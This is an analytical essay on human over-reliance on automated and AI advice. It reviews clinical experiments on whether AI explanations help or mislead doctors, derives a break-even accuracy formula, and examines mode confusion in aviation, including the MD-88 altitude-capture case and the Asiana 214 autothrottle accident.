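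None of these documents is binding. The 2024 paper describes itself as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA (2026) took comments on the next version until 12 August. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 and opened it for three months of consultation, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA wrote in response to the European Union's AI Act.

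EASA lists assistance to air traffic controllers among the uses aviation is already exploring, and its 2024 paper includes software that predicts how fast aircraft will climb and descend. Suppose such software advises a controller to turn one aircraft because it predicts that another will climb through the same altitude. The explanation "conflict predicted, high confidence" gives the controller nothing to check. But if the explanation is "assumes the other aircraft climbs to 36,000 feet", a controller who has just told that pilot to stop at 34,000 can see that the advice depends on an outdated plan.

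The explanation is useful here because it shows the controller an assumption to check against information the software does not have. It also has to be short, because two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots each close 5 nautical miles, a common minimum separation, in 20 seconds.

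## What experiments show about explanations in diagnosis

To find out whether doctors make better decisions when a diagnostic tool explains its advice, researchers would give some doctors the advice alone and others the same advice with an explanation, then report the results separately for right and wrong advice. Few studies do all of this. Some deliberately include wrong advice but never explain the advice. Others compare explained advice with no advice, which mixes the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice.

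The case material in these experiments usually contains enough information to reach the right answer. A doctor who had the right answer but dropped it because of bad advice fits the class 1 scenario, in which one input outweighs another that was correct. Researchers call this over-reliance, or automation bias.

### Wrong advice without reasons

Doctors follow wrong advice even when it comes with no explanation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and showed them suggested grades that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the very experienced 46 per cent.

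People also follow advice they only partly trust. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment in which 59 nurses and nine physicians read 21 short fictional cases, each with a recommendation from a language model. The researchers had made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants rated these about 0.8 points lower than the right ones on a seven-point trust scale, yet accepted half of them, and they rejected 16 per cent of the right ones. About two-thirds of their decisions were correct, whereas rejecting every recommendation would have been correct just over half the time. The participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody checked their licences.

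### What an explanation adds

An experiment with 457 clinicians found no clear evidence that explanations expose bad AI advice, as designers had hoped they would. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked the clinicians to find the cause of patients' acute breathing failure. Some of the advice came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. Heatmaps on the X-rays should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Biased advice lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without a heatmap and by 9.1 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

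Kayser and colleagues compared heatmaps with written reasons in a chest X-ray study with 85 healthcare practitioners. Written reasons alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heatmap reduced this over-reliance.

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the effect of written explanations, with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases. For each case, they divided 100 points among five possible drugs, saw a recommendation from the language model GPT-4o, and divided the points again. About half of the students also saw a paragraph of reasoning that went through the patient's history and test results. The advice was right in 73.4 per cent of cases, while the students had scored 61.7 per cent on a similar test beforehand. The table shows the average number of points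 they put on the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 87.4 | 14.3 |
| Advice with an explanation | 93.7 | 9.4 |
| Effect of the explanation | +6.3 | −4.9 |

Most of the harm came from the advice itself. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft of the study by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, also reports results for students who initially favoured the correct drug. When the advice was wrong, their points on that drug fell from about 80 to 36 if they saw the advice alone and to 21 if they also saw an explanation. The advice alone therefore accounted for roughly three-quarters of the larger fall. Explanations helped most when students had started out wrong. When the advice was right, these students ended with 75 points on the correct drug without an explanation and 88 with one.

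The researchers looked at how far the students moved their points and calculated how accurate they must have thought the software was. Without explanations, the students treated it as 84 per cent accurate when it was right and 76 per cent when it was wrong. With explanations, the figures were 88 and 79. The students overrated the software with or without explanations, but explanations made them overrate it more, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Khanna and colleagues think this happens because a language model writes equally persuasive reasons for right and wrong answers.

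Lay people showed the same pattern with photographs of moles. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the software classified ten of them correctly. Without help, people were right 69.7 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with each kind of help.

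| Shown with the prediction | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only a confidence level | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The kinds of explanation that helped more when the advice was right also hurt more when it was wrong. When the advice was wrong, written explanations lowered accuracy more than the bare prediction did, and the difference was statistically significant. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of help.

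The written explanations rarely described signs that were not in the picture and more often applied a loose criterion to an ambiguous feature. In one case the software called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma, and its explanation was that one half did not match the other. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Xu and colleagues concede that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone, so more cautious wording might have misled fewer people.

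Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to receive misleading explanations, correct explanations or none. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, a commentary, reports that the students had not yet started clinical training and answered 25 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. With only 37 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a benefit of the size that Khanna and colleagues found, so the two results may not conflict.

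### The accuracy at which explanations pay

Suppose that an explanation adds g points of accuracy when the advice is right and costs h points when it is wrong. If the advice is right in a share p of cases, the average effect is

net gain = p × g − (1 − p) × h

This is zero when p = h ÷ (g + h). If a tool's accuracy is below that break-even point, its users would do better with the answer alone.

For the Chinese medical students, g was 6.3 and h was 4.9. The net gain was therefore 0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9, or 3.3 points, and the break-even accuracy was 4.9 ÷ 11.2, or 44 per cent.

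The abstract of the earlier draft, which Chapman University hosts, gives a less favourable gain of 4.3 and loss of 4.6. It also gives a net gain of 3.2, but the formula gives 1.9 for those figures, with a break-even of 52 per cent. The 3.2 comes from the results section, where Khanna and colleagues report adjusted effects of 6.0 and 4.4. The gain and loss in the abstract match none of the draft's main results, so the later figures are safer to rely on.

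| Estimate | Gain (g) | Loss (h) | Accuracy of advice | Net gain | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, abstract of the draft | 4.3 | 4.6 | 73.4% | +1.9 | 52% |
| Students, adjusted results in the draft | 6.0 | 4.4 | 73.4% | +3.2 | 42% |
| Students, later version | 6.3 | 4.9 | 73.4% | +3.3 | 44% |
| Lay people and moles, written explanation against bare prediction | 4.8 | 6.5 | 83.3% | +2.9 | 58% |

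The last row shows the effects of the written explanation minus those of the bare prediction. An explanation lowered lay people's accuracy when the advice was wrong by more than it raised it when the advice was right, but their overall accuracy still improved because the software was right five times in six. On average, explanations improved accuracy in both studies, even though they reduced it when the advice was wrong.

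These break-even figures are rough. The draft's 95 per cent confidence intervals run from 4.9 to 7.7 for the students' gain and from 1.8 to 8.0 for their loss. Combining the extremes gives a break-even between 19 and 62 per cent.

The formula also gives every point of accuracy equal weight. If losing a point by talking a doctor out of the right treatment did three times as much harm as gaining a point did good, h would have to be tripled. The students' break-even would rise to 70 per cent and the lay people's to 80, only just below the accuracy of the advice they received. Accuracy also varies between groups of patients. A tool that is right 90 per cent of the time overall may be right only 40 per cent of the time for a group that was rare in its training data, and its explanations could do net harm for that group.

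Khanna and colleagues suggest showing explanations only when the software is confident, and calculate that this would beat showing them every time. The draft's figures do not clearly support that. They assume that the software is highly confident in 45 per cent of cases and right in 91 per cent of those. It would then be right in about 59 per cent of the remaining cases, which is above the break-even, so withholding explanations there would reduce accuracy. If g and h were the same in every case, selective explanations would add 2.3 points and universal ones 3.2. The draft's estimate of 3.8 for the selective policy requires explanations to help far more in the confident cases, with a g of nearly 10. That may be true, but the experiment did not test such a policy. Until someone does, the formula supports withholding explanations only for the kinds of case in which the software's accuracy is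 below break-even.

### Does expertise protect doctors?

The most encouraging result came from Xu and colleagues' second experiment, with 153 primary care doctors. The doctors looked at photographs of skin diseases and typed up to three diagnoses. The AI was right in about 79 per cent of cases. Working alone, the doctors put the correct disease first 11.5 per cent of the time, and using the AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

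Zewe writes that the doctors performed best with the prediction alone. They gained about 26 points with it and about 18 with a written explanation. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 21 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4 points in favour of the explanation, so the trial doesn't show that doctors do better without explanations. The doctors' confidence also matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI.

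The doctors' resistance to wrong advice is also hard to judge because their accuracy was already low, and a doctor who would have missed the diagnosis anyway cannot do worse by following the software. To allow for the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them. They counted people as deferential if they misdiagnosed every photograph on which the software was wrong. On a task this hard, people can meet that definition without deferring to the software. A doctor who ignored it, and had an 11.5 per cent chance of diagnosing each photograph correctly, would still miss all of the two or three photographs that counted about three-quarters of the time. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants performed worse on their own, since people who know less are more likely to meet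 the definition.

Other studies offer some evidence that experience helps. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong grades better than less experienced ones, though they still got more than half of those images wrong. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students diagnosed middle-ear disease from pictures of eardrums, with advice from a fictitious AI. Wrong advice lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians.

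Among the Chinese medical students, explanations did more harm to the abler ones when the advice was wrong. The quarter with the best initial judgements lost 10.0 points, and the weakest quarter lost 2.6. Like the skin doctors, the weakest students had little to lose. For able students who were unsure of themselves, the draft reports a gain of 3.6 points when the advice was right and a loss of 12.4 when it was wrong, so the advice had to be right about 78 per cent of the time for them to break even. It was less accurate than that, so explanations should have lowered these students' results by about 0.7 points on average, although the draft's table shows a gain of 1.0. The differences between abler and weaker students were not clearly significant, and all the students were still in training.

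A fairer measure of resistance would be the share of initially correct answers that people abandon after wrong advice. With this measure, researchers would not count novices as resisting when they had no correct answer to give up, and they could compare easy and hard tasks.

Doctors trained in AI literacy can still be misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some were offered error-free suggestions, and others were offered suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. About 70 per cent consulted ChatGPT, and the group offered flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. If the errors affected only the physicians who read them, the average effect on those physicians was about 1.4 times the average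 across the whole group.

Every group in the trial had ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed suggestions are worse than none. Every group had also taken the training course, which may have helped without solving the problem. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or limited studies and does not show how large or lasting the harm is.

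### Longer reasons and better answers

One trial found that detailed reasoning helped radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and asked for a diagnosis in free text. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a brief answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. The brief answers averaged 63 words and sometimes paraphrased the case, so they contained some explanation.

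| | Brief answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own first diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over working without AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes. The bottom row supports this in comparison with the list but not with the brief answer. Radiologists repeated the model's mistakes about equally often in the step-by-step and brief formats. The model also gave one more correct diagnosis in 20 with the step-by-step prompt than with the brief one, which could account for up to 5 of the 7 points between the two groups.

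The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead in a regression that controlled for whether the model's diagnoses and explanations were correct. But its advantage disappeared when they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. In those cases, the radiologists scored 94 per cent with step-by-step reasoning, 96 with the list and 90 with the brief answer. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, so it doesn't settle the question either.

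The figures on repeated mistakes have a similar weakness. GPT-4 was wrong in four cases with step-by-step reasoning and in seven with the list, so the groups did not see the same mistakes. A radiologist who repeated one of GPT-4's mistakes may also have made it independently. A designer who wants to know whether reasons help doctors catch errors needs to separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the better answers. A hospital that wants the best results from a particular model may not need to, because asking for step-by-step reasoning would bring both.

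Khanna and colleagues tested another common proposal, showing uncertainty. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw two with probabilities, such as 70 and 30 per cent. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation reduced the points on the correct drug by 6.6 with probabilities and by 3.1 without them. The researchers suggest that a convincing story turns a tentative recommendation into a firm one. Among students who saw an explanation, those shown probabilities still ended with more points on the correct drug than those shown a single recommendation (11.6 against 7.3), but the explanation removed nearly half the benefit of showing probabilities.

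### Why the results differ

How much AI helps with diagnosis depends heavily on the task. Sánchez finds the strongest evidence for AI in searches for abnormalities. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. A doctor can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, but a diagnosis that has to account for a patient's whole history is harder to check.

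Doctors can also rely on AI too little on open-ended cases. In the one randomised trial of open-ended reasoning that Sánchez includes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and doctors without it scored 74, although the model alone scored 92. Explanations that make advice more persuasive could be useful in such cases, but they would do harm if the model were usually wrong.

Researchers also choose how often the advice is wrong. The rate was 17 per cent in the experiment with moles, 27 per cent for the Chinese medical students and 52 per cent for the nurses and physicians in Choudhury's study. A high rate provides more data on h, which can be measured only when the advice is wrong. If a tool is right 90 per cent of the time, only 100 of every 1,000 cases can be used to measure h. But a high rate can change how people behave. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after each case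 whether the recommendation had been right, and trust declined modestly over the 21 cases. Doctors who use a good tool for months, often without ever learning of its errors, may be less wary.

For this reason, a hospital shouldn't apply the overall result of an experiment to its own tool. It should take separate estimates of g and h from doctors and cases like its own, and combine them with the accuracy it has measured locally. Even this works only if g and h stay the same when the error rate changes, which no experiment described here has tested.

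### Committing to a diagnosis first

Several researchers recommend that doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues tested this order by having half of the participants decide first and the other half see the AI first. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by 8 points on average, which was not statistically significant, and the share of deferential doctors by 19 points when the AI gave written explanations. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. These results are less decisive than Xu and colleagues suggest when they call them clear evidence for deciding first.

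The Chinese medical students all gave their own answers before they saw the AI's advice. Those who chose the correct drug had put about 80 of their 100 points on it, but they still moved most of those points after seeing the wrong advice. They had reason to take the advice seriously, since the researchers had told them that the AI was right more than 70 per cent of the time and paid them for accuracy.

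*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* describes another trial, in which students chose a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's advice and could then revise their choice. Only about 15 per cent changed their diagnosis without a warning and 16 per cent with one. On average, students moved 15 per cent of the way towards the advice, half as far as people usually do in experiments of this kind. The warning made no measurable difference, but so few students changed their minds that there was little reliance for it to reduce.

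Committing first may also affect confidence more than it affects decisions. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists graded mammograms, saw the AI's output and graded them again. They changed the grade in 9.7 per cent of readings and changed their confidence, usually upwards, in 19.2 per cent. Nobody reread the images without AI, so the second look alone may have raised their confidence.

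Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little if they came afterwards. If that holds generally, doctors who commit to a hypothesis first will be less influenced by any advice, right or wrong. A hospital that asks doctors to do this would lose some of the benefit of a very accurate tool but gain protection against its errors. This is most worthwhile where doctors are already good at the task, or where the tool's mistakes are dangerous and hard to notice.

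Even if recording the first diagnosis doesn't make doctors more resistant to the tool's advice, it shows when the advice has changed a doctor's mind. Xu and colleagues suggest that software could request a second human opinion whenever the advice changes the diagnosis significantly. The second doctor should give an opinion before seeing the tool's explanation, or the same explanation may convince both doctors.

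## When the operator's mental model does not match the automation

People who work with an automated system for months form lasting beliefs about it and use them to predict what it will do next. *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions* (Thomas, 2018) gives the example of automated parking, which shows three ways such beliefs can be wrong.

Suppose a driver briefly grabs the steering wheel while the car is parking itself. This switches the parking system off, but the driver thinks it is still on, which is a mistake about the system's current state or mode. The driver may have missed the change. Or the driver may never have known that grabbing the wheel switches the system off, which is a mistake about how the automation behaves in general.

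A driver can also be wrong about what the automation can do. Thomas mentions Volvo's XC60, which came with standard automatic braking but could detect pedestrians only if the buyer paid for a $3,000 option. A driver without the option might still expect the car to brake for a pedestrian.

A light showing whether the parking system is on would correct the driver's mistaken belief about its mode, but the driver would still not know why the system had turned off or what the car cannot detect.

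In aviation, this mismatch is usually called mode confusion. The definition in Rosenkrans (2008) covers crews who are wrong about which mode the automation is in and crews who do not fully understand how it behaves in certain modes.

### "Oops, it didn't arm"

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied mode confusion for NASA in the early 1990s. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, brought together pilots' experiences with the flight management system, the computer that pilots use to program a route, and an experiment on how well pilots understood it. One of their later papers has the title *How in the world did we ever get into that mode?*

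In another NASA study, 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The researchers described five cases in which a crew strayed from the assigned altitude. Rushby (2002) retells one of these, which became a standard example, in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*.

Air traffic control had cleared the crew to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set 5,000 feet on the autopilot panel. This armed the altitude capture, which levels the aircraft off at the chosen height. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level off, switching to a mode called ALT CAP and disarming the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to set a climb rate of about 4,000 feet per minute.

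Earlier in the climb, turning the wheel would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. Now it cancelled the levelling-off, and because the capture was no longer armed, nothing limited the climb. The only sign that the wheel could now do this was that "ALT" had disappeared from one window of a display. As the aircraft passed 5,000 feet, the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

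The capture had in fact armed and then disarmed itself, so a pilot who accepts the captain's explanation and makes sure next time that the capture is armed will not prevent a repeat.

### Running two models side by side

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, and separately John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, showed how to look for such surprises systematically. The analyst draws a state diagram of the machine, which shows its states and the events that move it from one to another. A second state diagram shows how the operator believes the machine works. The analyst then runs both diagrams together on the same events.

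If the machine is in state m and the operator's model is in state u, an event e moves the pair to a new pair:

(m, u) → (M(m, e), U(u, e))

Here M gives the machine's next state and U the next state in the operator's model. The analyst specifies which pairs of states agree, meaning that the operator would correctly predict what the machine does. Software can then try every sequence of events and report any that leads to a mismatched pair. The operator's model may be much simpler than the machine, since a pilot can leave out details that don't affect flying the aircraft.

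A hypothetical autothrottle in SPEED mode adjusts the thrust to hold a selected speed. If the pilot pulls the thrust levers back by hand, it switches to HOLD and does not move them again until he presses a reset button. The pilot, however, thinks the override ends when he lets go of the levers.

| Event | Autothrottle | Pilot's model |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot pulls the levers to idle | Goes into HOLD | Goes into OVERRIDE |
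| The pilot lets go | Stays in HOLD | Returns to SPEED |
| The aircraft gets too slow | Adds thrust in SPEED, does nothing in HOLD | Adds thrust in SPEED, does nothing in OVERRIDE |
| The pilot presses reset | Returns to SPEED | Returns to SPEED |

With the autothrottle's state first and the pilot's belief second, the sequence that causes the trouble is:

(SPEED, SPEED) → pilot pulls the levers → (HOLD, OVERRIDE) → pilot lets go → (HOLD, SPEED)

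The middle pair agrees despite the different names, because in both states the thrust stays where the pilot put it. The last pair does not agree, but nothing looks wrong at first because the aircraft may still be flying faster than the selected speed. Once the aircraft gets too slow, the pilot expects more thrust, but the thrust does not increase.

A comparison like this can reveal several kinds of mismatch:

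- The machine and the operator's model are in states that respond differently to the same event, as in (HOLD, SPEED).
- The machine makes a change that is missing from the operator's model. The MD-88 autopilot did this when it disarmed the capture near 5,000 feet.
- The operator's model contains a change that the machine does not make, such as the return to SPEED when the pilot lets go.

An operator's mental model may omit a mode change that the automation makes, or include one that it doesn't make. Either error is a mistake about how the automation behaves in general, and the operator can hold it for years without harm. Once the event tied to that change occurs, the operator is also wrong about the current mode.

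Rushby tested the MD-88 case with a program called Murφ. He assumed a pilot who believes that an armed capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the chosen altitude or the pilot disarms it. Murφ took a quarter of a second to find the sequence that had occurred in the simulator: the pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot selects a vertical speed. Rushby then tried to repair the design, starting with a change that Leveson and Palmer had proposed after checking it by hand.

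| Change to the autopilot | Mismatch that Murφ found next |
|---|---|
| The capture stays armed until the aircraft is holding its altitude | If the pilot presses "altitude hold" during the climb, the capture disarms, but the pilot thinks it is still armed |
| "Altitude hold" suspends the capture without disarming it | If the pilot presses the capture button again during the levelling-off, the capture disarms, but the aircraft levels off anyway |
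| The capture button does nothing during the levelling-off | None |

The repairs show why it helps to check every possible sequence, since a test pilot in a simulator can try only a small fraction of them. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their change might have side effects, but had not reported this one. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, so his results illustrate the method and are not findings about the MD-88.

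### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), attributes the accident partly to the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation.

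The pilot flying was an experienced captain, but he was training on the 777 and had flown it for only 33.5 hours. The instructor beside him was on his first flight as an instructor. The weather was clear, but the radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service. Lacagnina (2014) reports in *Mismanaged Descent* that the aircraft was 450 feet too high when it started the final approach.

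The pilot selected a mode called "flight level change" to descend faster. In this mode, the autopilot and autothrottle take the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. Less than a minute earlier, the pilot had set 3,000 feet, the altitude to climb to if he abandoned the landing. The aircraft was below that, so it began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. In this mode, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle into HOLD, so it stopped controlling the speed.

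| Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | 169 | The thrust is at idle |
| 1,300 | 165 | The instructor says "speed", and the pilot selects 137 knots |
| 500 | 137 | The aircraft is at the selected speed and slightly above the correct path, but it is descending too fast and the thrust is still at idle |
| 219 | About 130 | All the lights beside the runway that show the approach angle are red, meaning "too low". The instructor says "it's low", and the pilot raises the nose |
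| About 90 | 109–114, depending on the account | The instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 39 | 103 | The stall warning starts. The engines are still speeding up |

The aircraft hit the seawall seconds later, at 11:28 local time. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (Cox), an NTSB investigator who worked on the case writes that the levers had been at idle for 70 seconds. The speed was below the selected 137 knots for the last 28 of those seconds.

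All three types of mistaken belief were present. The pilot thought the autothrottle was controlling the speed when it was in HOLD. He thought it would resume control after he had moved the levers by hand. He also thought it would "wake up" and add thrust if the aircraft got too slow, whatever else happened. The 777 has such a feature, but it does not work in HOLD. The other two pilots in the cockpit also told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to engage and hold the speed.

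Thomas and Malmquist analysed the accident with STPA-family methods. In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thomas (2020) presents the pilot's raising the nose at low speed as one of the unsafe control actions. If the engines had been adding thrust, as he believed, raising the nose would have been a reasonable way to correct a low approach. But the engines were at idle, so it slowed the aircraft further.

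Thomas and Malmquist also identify a less obvious belief. On the 777, the autothrottle leaves HOLD if the autopilot is off and both pilots' flight directors, which display guidance bars, are off at the same time. The pilot flying asked for the flight directors to be turned off, and the instructor replied "okay". But the instructor left his or her own flight director on, and nothing showed the pilot that it was still on. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the board, states that the two were never off together. If they had been, the autothrottle would have returned to holding 137 knots.

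The missing indication of the instructor's switch falls in Thomas's class 2, inadequate feedback. The rest is mainly class 1, because the displays correctly showed HOLD and the falling speed. The display highlighted the change to HOLD for ten seconds, but nobody noticed.

Misunderstanding the autothrottle does not fully explain why nobody looked at the speed. Cox thinks the crew had ample time to act and finds this hard to understand on a sunny day with the runway in full view. According to AeroSafety World, the NTSB's William Bramble told a safety conference that the instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24. Bramble explained that people look where they expect to find something, and that this crew believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed. They were also busy and tired.

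The pilot might have felt the loss of speed through the control column. As an aircraft slows, the pilot has to pull harder to keep the nose up, unless he adjusts the trim to take the load off. But this pilot had not trimmed since disconnecting the autopilot and was already pulling with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so a few more pounds were hard to notice.

### Why mistaken beliefs last

Pilots learn much of what they know about automation on the job. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which pilots estimated that 42 per cent of what they had learned about automation came from airline flying. Sixty per cent did not feel fully comfortable with the automation until they had flown the aircraft for about three months. Learning on the job prepares pilots well for common situations but poorly for rare ones. If an exception arises on one flight in 1,000, a pilot has about a 90 per cent chance of completing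 100 flights without meeting it.

Even when the situation does arise, the feedback may fit the wrong belief as well as it fits the right one. On flight 214, the speed was above the selected value for roughly the first 42 of the 70 seconds at idle. A working autothrottle would also have kept the thrust at idle for most of that time, to let the aircraft slow down. At 500 feet, the speed was exactly 137 knots and falling, but a pilot would expect to see the same number if the autothrottle were holding the speed there.

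After that, the two beliefs led to different predictions, but the crew had less than half a minute to notice. A pilot who notices in time will probably push the levers forward and carry on, and may conclude that the autothrottle was slow or faulty, much as the MD-88 captain concluded that the capture had not armed.

### Sixty patients and a wrong label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians correct a wrong belief when they see the results of their decisions often and immediately. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

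The drug worked equally well in both groups, so the labels did not predict its effectiveness. It was moderately effective in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, and had no effect in the second, which had 118. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

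| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Received the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients labelled "high" and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. The physicians' opinion of AI in general made no measurable difference to how often they gave the drug. The research group had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users.

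In the first experiment, the physicians' choices produced evidence that seemed to support the label. Because they treated more of the "high" patients, about 65 per cent of that group would have recovered, against 48 per cent of the "low" group. Anyone who compared only these overall rates would have thought the AI was right. To find the error, a physician had to compare "high" and "low" patients separately among the treated and the untreated. On average, each physician left only about three "high" patients untreated.

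That cannot explain the second experiment, in which 70 per cent of patients in both groups recovered whatever the physician did. The physicians had plenty of untreated patients for comparison, about 25 each on average, and still thought the drug worked.

The ratings may exaggerate the mistake. A physician who thought the question was about how often treated patients got better would answer 70, which is very close to the "high" group's ratings in both experiments. But treated patients recovered just as often in the "low" group, so this reading doesn't explain the 20-point gap.

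Sixty patients give one physician little evidence. By chance alone, recovery rates among the treated "high" and "low" patients would often differ by ten points or more. A physician who assumed that a hospital would use only a tested system could reasonably have kept some trust in the labels. Vinas and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI worked or whether anyone had validated it. They accept that deferring to it might have been sensible, but argue that the ratings should still have followed the outcomes more closely. Chance would have favoured the "low" group as often as the "high" one, so it cannot explain why the ratings differed, on average, in the direction of the labels.

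The experiments had no group that received the same labels from a human colleague, so they do not show that a belief is harder to correct when it comes from AI. The task was also artificial, and real physicians know much more about their patients. Even so, the participants saw 60 clear results, each immediately after a decision. A pilot who encounters the HOLD exception once in several years, and sees an ambiguous speed reading, has much less to learn from.

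### Training or simpler automation?

The NTSB concluded that both better training and a simpler design could reduce errors like the Asiana pilot's. Boeing's manual was unclear about the exception, and the airline's training slides did not mention it. Instructors demonstrated the wake-up feature in the simulator, but never a case in which it does not work. Many other 777 pilots whom the investigators interviewed did not know about the exception either.

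Some evidence suggests that telling pilots about the exception would not have been enough. Cox writes that one instructor had encountered it several times while flying and taught his students about it, including the pilot of flight 214. If he is right, the pilot had heard the warning within the previous few months and still relied on the autothrottle. An account from Informa Markets contradicts Cox, stating that the instructor who taught the captain's class did not understand the exception himself. The same account describes a United Airlines 777 captain who was asked about HOLD four years after the accident and got it wrong. That is only one person, but the case was well known among pilots by then.

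Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have been designed to keep the aircraft at a safe speed even in HOLD. KQED reports that American and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem. But Boeing designed HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust briefly without disconnecting the autothrottle, as they had to on older aircraft. If the invented autothrottle returned to SPEED whenever the pilot let go of the levers, it would match the pilot's belief, but a pilot could no longer let go and have the thrust stay at idle.

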